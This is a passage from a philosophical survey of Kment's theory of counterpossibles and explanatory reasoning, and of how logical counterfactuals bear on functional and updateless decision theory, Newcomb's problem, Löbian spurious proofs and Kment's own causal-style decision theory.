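Either answer is also hard to get from Kment's ordering without first settling the dispute. If numbers help to explain the orbit of Mars, then a world without numbers is no closer to the actual world for matching it in that orbit, and there is no reason to think that Mars would still follow it. If numbers do not help to explain the orbit, the match can count toward closeness, and Mars would keep its orbit.

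The laws of physics may help here. If there were no numbers, a law that assigns a number to the force between two bodies would seem to yield no result, but a law that compares physical quantities directly, without mentioning numbers, could yield the same orbit as before. So the thought experiment at least leads to a question we can investigate separately, which is whether the fundamental laws need numbers.

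In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017), Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley change one mathematical truth instead of removing mathematics altogether. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years. A common explanation is that 13 is prime, which helps them avoid predators with shorter life cycles. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley suppose that 13 also had the factors 2 and 6. They keep as much of the rest of mathematics as they can without contradiction, and they hold fixed how mathematical structure maps onto the physical world. The change in arithmetic then carries over to the cicadas, whose 13-year cycle would lose its advantage.

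The result depends heavily on holding that mapping fixed. Someone who instead held the insects' history fixed could say that the cicadas would live as they do and arithmetic would no longer describe them correctly. Kment's criterion gives a principled reason not to hold their history fixed, but only if the primeness of 13 helps to explain that history. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley show in detail how mathematics could make a difference, but a sceptic about mathematical explanation can still refuse to hold the mapping fixed.

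### The circularity worry

The trouble with the orbit of Mars raises a more general worry. Kment uses explanation to decide which worlds are close, and then uses closeness to test explanations, so it is unclear how anyone could learn anything new this way.

Kment answers in the *Précis of Modality and Explanatory Reasoning* that people use explanatory knowledge they already have to gain different explanatory knowledge from the test. Suppose that Susie slept badly on Saturday because of a noisy neighbour. To keep her tiredness fixed while imagining the weekend without Fred's remark, we need to know that the remark did not cause her tiredness, but we do not need to know already that it caused the fight.

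This answer works well for Fred and Susie, where the old knowledge is easy to get. It helps less with numbers, where the knowledge needed to rank the worlds seems to be what is in dispute. The test may be of little use in some cases that require impossible worlds, though it is not circular in principle.

Lange (2015), in *Comments on Kment's Modality and Explanatory Reasoning*, raises a different worry about circularity. He suspects that on Kment's account the necessity of a proposition would partly explain itself. Kment replies in *Replies to Sullivan and Lange* that a proposition is necessary because, roughly, it follows logically from the metaphysical laws and the truths about which principles are metaphysical laws, and that none of these facts is about what is necessary.

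Lange also asks why laws explain events but events never explain laws. He suggests that a fact cannot explain another fact that is more necessary than itself, which would make necessity more basic than Kment allows. Kment's counterexample is the fact that either it is a law that nothing moves faster than light, or Obama is president (as he was when Kment wrote). The law makes this fact highly necessary, but Obama's presidency, which is less necessary, also helps to explain it. The counterexample is effective against Lange's principle, though Kment admits that his own theory does not explain the asymmetry.

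### Where the test fails

In *Causation*, Kment (2010) discusses a case of preemption, in which one cause forestalls another that would have had the same effect. Susie and Billy both plan to smash a bottle with a brick. Susie gets there first and throws, so Billy doesn't. Her throw causes the bottle to shatter, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy would have, and the bottle would still have shattered. In a case of overdetermination, Fred's brick and Susie's hit the bottle at the same time. Both impacts seem to be causes, but if either had not occurred, the other would still have shattered the bottle.

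Such cases are a serious problem for theories on which causation consists in counterfactual dependence. Kment can explain them. If Susie had not thrown, Billy's plan and the laws would still have determined that the bottle would shatter. But the determination idea does not imply that facts sufficient for an effect include all its causes, so this leaves open whether her throw was a cause. Counterfactual dependence can therefore support a causal claim, but its absence is poor evidence against one.

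The test can also go wrong in the other direction, by finding a dependence where there is no explanation. In one example, a hydrogen bomb explodes in Detroit at noon, and the pressure wave destroys Ann Arbor at 12:03. Only a huge miracle could have saved Ann Arbor after the explosion, so at the closest worlds where Ann Arbor survives, the bomb never goes off and Detroit survives too. Detroit's destruction therefore depends counterfactually on Ann Arbor's, although Ann Arbor's destruction did not cause it. Kment replies that people should ask why a dependence holds before drawing a conclusion from it, and that the reasoning behind the counterfactual usually makes the answer obvious. The answer may be less obvious with impossible suppositions. If 13 had extra factors, other parts of arithmetic might have to change too, and a difference in the cicadas could come from those changes.

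Lange's counterexamples involve laws. Coulomb's law covers the forces between all electric charges, but it can be restricted to a law for like charges or a law for unlike charges. Lange points out that the truth of the law for unlike charges depends counterfactually on the truth of the law for like charges, but is not explained by it. Kment replies that his rule does not apply, because the truth of a restricted law is not one of the three kinds of fact the rule covers. He says he limited the rule to those kinds of fact to make it as reliable as possible.

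The rule covers only fundamental natural laws, but Kment places no such restriction on metaphysical laws. If one metaphysical law could give rise to two others, a similar counterexample might arise among them. He has a partial defence, because he thinks that truths about the natures of things are sparse, so a consequence of such a truth need not itself be a truth about the nature of something. A restricted version of a truth about gold might then not be a metaphysical law.

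## Logical counterfactuals in functional and updateless decision theory

Kment holds that people need impossible scenarios mainly to test explanations, not to make decisions. Supporters of the related theories functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) think that good decisions require them too. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed computation and compare what would happen if that computation returned different outputs. It can return only one, so supposing any other output means supposing that a false mathematical claim is true. Such suppositions are called logical counterfactuals.

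### Newcomb's problem and the output of a program

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

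Causal decision theorists choose the act with the best effects. They take both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and the other box adds $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news. They take only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, also take one box, but they reject the evidential theory because of an imaginary case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Not smoking would be good news, but it would not prevent cancer, so they think the agent should smoke. In their view, the cases differ because the predictor uses a model of the agent's decision procedure and the lesion does not. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288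 + 1048 because they compute the same sum. Similarly, the agent and the predictor's model compute the same function.

The agent should therefore ask what would happen if this function returned "one box" or "both boxes". The prediction changes with the output, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) has a similar starting point. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) imagines a program S that has access to its own source code and must choose an output. S should evaluate what would happen if it returned Y instead of Z. Every program that calls S would then receive Y, and any differently written program that always gives the same output as S would also return Y. Dai treats the physical world as one large program that calls S.

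In one of Dai's examples, S has $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, S is asked to give up the $100. If it lands tails, a predictor gives S $10,000, but only if she predicts that S would have paid on heads. If the predictor is perfect, a policy of paying leaves S with $5,050 on average, and refusing leaves S with $100. S therefore pays even after learning that the coin landed heads, which is why the theory is called updateless. To compare these policies, S needs to know what the predictor would do if S returned "pay". Dai leaves that to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

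### Vacuism and spurious proofs

Suppose the agent's function in fact returns "one box". If vacuism is correct, the agent would have received $1,001,000 had the function returned "both boxes", and would also have received nothing. Every outcome would follow from the output that the function does not return. An agent who doesn't yet know which output that is can't use these counterfactuals to compare the options.

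In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique based on a referee's report, Schwarz (2018) concludes that FDT is "doomed" if its suppositions work like those in proofs by contradiction. A vacuist could still try to defend FDT's advice, but would have to replace the counterfactuals with something else.

A related problem arises, even without a predictor, in versions of UDT where the agent chooses by searching for proofs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) describes an agent that knows its own program and can take either $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. The problem comes from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

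1. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".
2. Suppose that P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if ... then" statement with a false antecedent is true.
4. So if P is provable, it is true, and the agent's formal system can prove this.
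5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is called a spurious proof. It is valid, but it leads the agent to reject the $10 on the basis of a conditional that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. The LessWrong post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) shows that an agent could find such a proof by accident. If the better option's payoff takes a long calculation to work out, a spurious proof can be shorter than a genuine one because it skips that calculation, so an agent that tries short proofs first may find the spurious one first. Uncertainty does not remove the problem. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent who is 95% sure of being in this situation can make the same mistake within that 95%.

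The conditionals in these proofs are not counterfactuals. But vacuism would give counterfactuals about false outputs the same defect.

### The missing account

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT compared with causal decision theory. They would like an operation that revises an agent's beliefs as if a given logical sentence were true, but they do not know how to define it, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the output of its decision function. The agent sets the output, updates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, this gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing only because the graph includes the prediction's dependence on the function.

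They say that finding such graphs is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, but regard it as a technical difficulty, since people already reason quite well about mathematical claims that may be false. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) had already tried graphs and proof searches. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares also acknowledge that a full specification of FDT needs non-trivial logical counterfactuals.

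In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note" because nobody can tell what it recommends without an account of logical counterfactuals. He also doubts that a good account would help. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might have no atoms, and therefore no boxes of money. Alternatively, a contradiction might make every claim true there.

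Schwarz adds that if an agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic but supposes an output that those axioms rule out, its probabilities are no longer coherent. He wonders why the agent does not instead suppose something that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box".

Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The phrase "the agent's decision algorithm" can refer to different algorithms in different worlds, so the claim that the agent's algorithm would have returned something else can be true without any change in mathematics. Kocurek thinks this is enough for most people, who do not know what algorithm they use. But an artificial agent that knows its own source code and keeps it fixed in everything it supposes would still need counterpossibles. Kocurek replies to the worry about probability by distinguishing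 what "not" means to the agent from what it means to the theorist. An agent that supposes a contradiction in its own language can still have probabilities that are coherent in the theorist's language.

Supposing a different algorithm leads the agent to one-box only if the agent supposes that the algorithm was already different when the predictor examined it. If the algorithm had changed afterwards, the prediction would have been the same and two-boxing would have paid more.

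### Applying Kment's ordering

Kocurek lists Kment's 2014 book among the accounts that might supply these counterfactuals, but does not apply it to FDT. The application below is a reconstruction from the book's rules.

Call the agent's function f, and suppose that in Newcomb's problem it actually returns "both boxes". Anyone can calculate this output in finitely many steps from the definition of f and elementary arithmetic. The supposition that f returned "one box" is therefore consistent in itself but contradicts the definition and arithmetic taken together. Kment's worlds must be logically consistent, so either the definition or part of arithmetic must be false in a world where f returns "one box". The definition is a metaphysical law because it states what it is to be f, and Kment ranks mathematics as highly as the metaphysical laws. His rules do not settle which would be the smaller loss.

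Giving up the definition would not help the agent decide. "f" would then stand for a different function, but the agent and the predictor's model would still run the same code. Since arithmetic would be unchanged, that code would still return "both boxes", and neither the act nor the prediction would change. FDT requires a world where arithmetic is different and the agent and the model both still run f.

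Under Kment's explanatory criterion, the prediction in such a world depends on whether the mathematical fact that f returns "both boxes" helps explain the predictor's physical state.

Perhaps f's output does not help explain the prediction, because earlier physical states and the laws of nature fully explain the state of the predictor's brain or computer. If so, match in the prediction counts toward closeness, and the prediction stays the same. But the agent's own movements have the same kind of explanation, so if f had returned "one box", the agent would still have taken both. The supposition is therefore useful only if it also includes the act, so that f returns "one box" and the agent takes one box. With the prediction fixed, two-boxing then yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, as causal decision theorists say.

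On the other hand, mathematics seems to explain why two calculators with different wiring agree. If mathematics helps to explain the prediction in the same way, we need not hold the prediction fixed. But this shows only that the prediction might have been different, just as another number might have won the lottery if the organisers had used the other machine. FDT requires that the prediction *would* have been different.

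That would follow if part of what it is to run f correctly is to produce whatever f returns. This would be a metaphysical law, so it would weigh heavily in Kment's ordering. The fact that the predictor's model runs f could also count towards closeness, since it was true before the model produced any output. At the closest worlds, the model would then return "one box" and the predictor would normally put the million in the box.

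Even so, MacAskill's worry remains. For f to return something else, some principle of elementary arithmetic must fail. If that principle is among the mathematical truths that help to explain laws of nature, then matches in those laws and in the events they explain no longer count toward closeness. The agent could not then be confident that there would be any money in the boxes. FDT needs the change in arithmetic to affect the prediction but little else, and Kment's criterion does not guarantee this. Whether the change would be so limited depends on a disputed view of how mathematics explains physical events, as does the question of what would happen if there were no numbers.

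### Kment's own decision theory

Kment does not use impossible worlds in his own decision theory, which he presents in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* (2023). He begins with a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws guarantee that the agent will not raise an arm. The agent is certain that determinism is true, and must choose between two bets:

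| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Do not raise it | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

If the agent raises an arm, P is false and the agent loses $1. If not, P is true and the agent wins $1. So it seems clear that the agent should not raise an arm. But the agent cannot affect the past or the laws, and raising an arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so standard causal decision theory recommends raising it. According to Kment, the theory goes wrong by giving weight to worlds where the agent raises an arm although P is true, even though the agent already knows that no such world is actual.

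Kment's remedy is to hold fixed all the facts that the decision does not causally affect, including the laws and, normally, the whole past. An option is as good as its outcome at the possible worlds where the agent takes it and all these facts hold. If these facts rule the option out, there are no such worlds, so the agent should assess each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them.

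The results for Newcomb's problem depend on whether the agent thinks these facts determine the choice. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

| The agent is certain that the unaffected facts ... | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| determine the choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| do not determine the choice | $500,000 | $501,000 |

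If the facts determine the choice, one-boxing is compatible with them only if the agent will take one box. Assuming that one-boxing is compatible with the facts therefore makes it 99% likely that the million is there. If the facts do not determine the choice, both options are compatible with them, so the assumption adds no information and the probability stays at 50%. An agent who is unsure whether the facts determine the choice should use a weighted average of the evidential and causal assessments.

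Kment must therefore reject the usual argument for two-boxing, that an option is better if it pays more in every possible state of the things the agent can't influence. Ahmed's bet gives him an independent reason to reject it, since by the same reasoning the agent should raise an arm. He keeps the principle only for cases where the probabilities of those states would not change on the assumption that either option is compatible with the unaffected facts.

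One objection is that his theory makes too much depend on a tiny difference. An agent might be certain that the unaffected facts give one of the two options a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on. One-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000 at every step. But once the agent is certain that the facts fully determine the choice, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000.

Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising because the relevant probabilities jump too. These are the probabilities of getting the million on the assumption that a given option is compatible with the unaffected facts. That assumption is uninformative as long as the agent is certain that both options are compatible with those facts, but it becomes highly informative once the agent thinks that only one is. This explains the jump, but someone who finds the jump implausible could take it as a reason to reject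 the rule that produces it.

An agent that knows it is a deterministic program on reliable hardware could use Kment's theory to justify one-boxing without supposing that any mathematical truth is false. But the theory does not always agree with FDT. If the opaque box were transparent and the agent saw the million inside, Yudkowsky and Soares would still take one box. Kment's principle implies that the agent should take both, since the million is a known fact that the decision doesn't affect. In the smoking case, on Kment's theory, an agent that is certain that the unaffected facts determine its choice should follow evidential decision theory and not smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT partly to avoid that result.

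### Impossible worlds with the same past and laws

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson (not the Timothy Williamson who defends vacuism) have also tried to repair causal decision theory. As Kment describes their proposal, the agent should ignore any outcome that the option certainly could not produce without breaking the actual laws. In Ahmed's bet, this rules out both winning by raising an arm and losing by not raising it, so the agent should not raise it.

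This does not solve another of Ahmed's cases, in which an agent is confident that a deterministic law L is true and must either assert it or deny it. Suppose the agent in fact denies it. On Lewis's account, the closest worlds where the agent asserts L contain a small miracle that makes L false, so the assertion would have been false too. Sandgren and Williamson suggest two possible solutions. One is that the agent does not face a genuine decision. The other, which draws on Nolan's work, is that the closest worlds have the same past as ours and obey the same laws perfectly, even when the past and the laws rule out the act. These worlds are impossible, but L is still true at them, so the assertion would have been true.

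Kment objects that Sandgren and Williamson need separate repairs for the two cases, while his own rule handles both. He also gives a variant of the arm bet in which even both repairs together fail. Someone tossed a biased coin yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. Raising an arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Not raising it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Under determinism, an agent who raises an arm can win only if the coin landed heads, so the chance of winning is 40%, against 60% for not raising it. But raising an arm still comes out as the better option under both repairs, because winning by raising an arm need not break any law.

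The impossible worlds that Sandgren and Williamson consider would not provide the logical counterfactuals that FDT needs, because they keep the actual past, including the prediction. In his book, Kment allows no worlds that contain a contradiction, so he may also have to exclude these. If the past and the laws logically imply that the agent takes both boxes, a world with the same past and laws in which the agent takes only one contains a contradiction.
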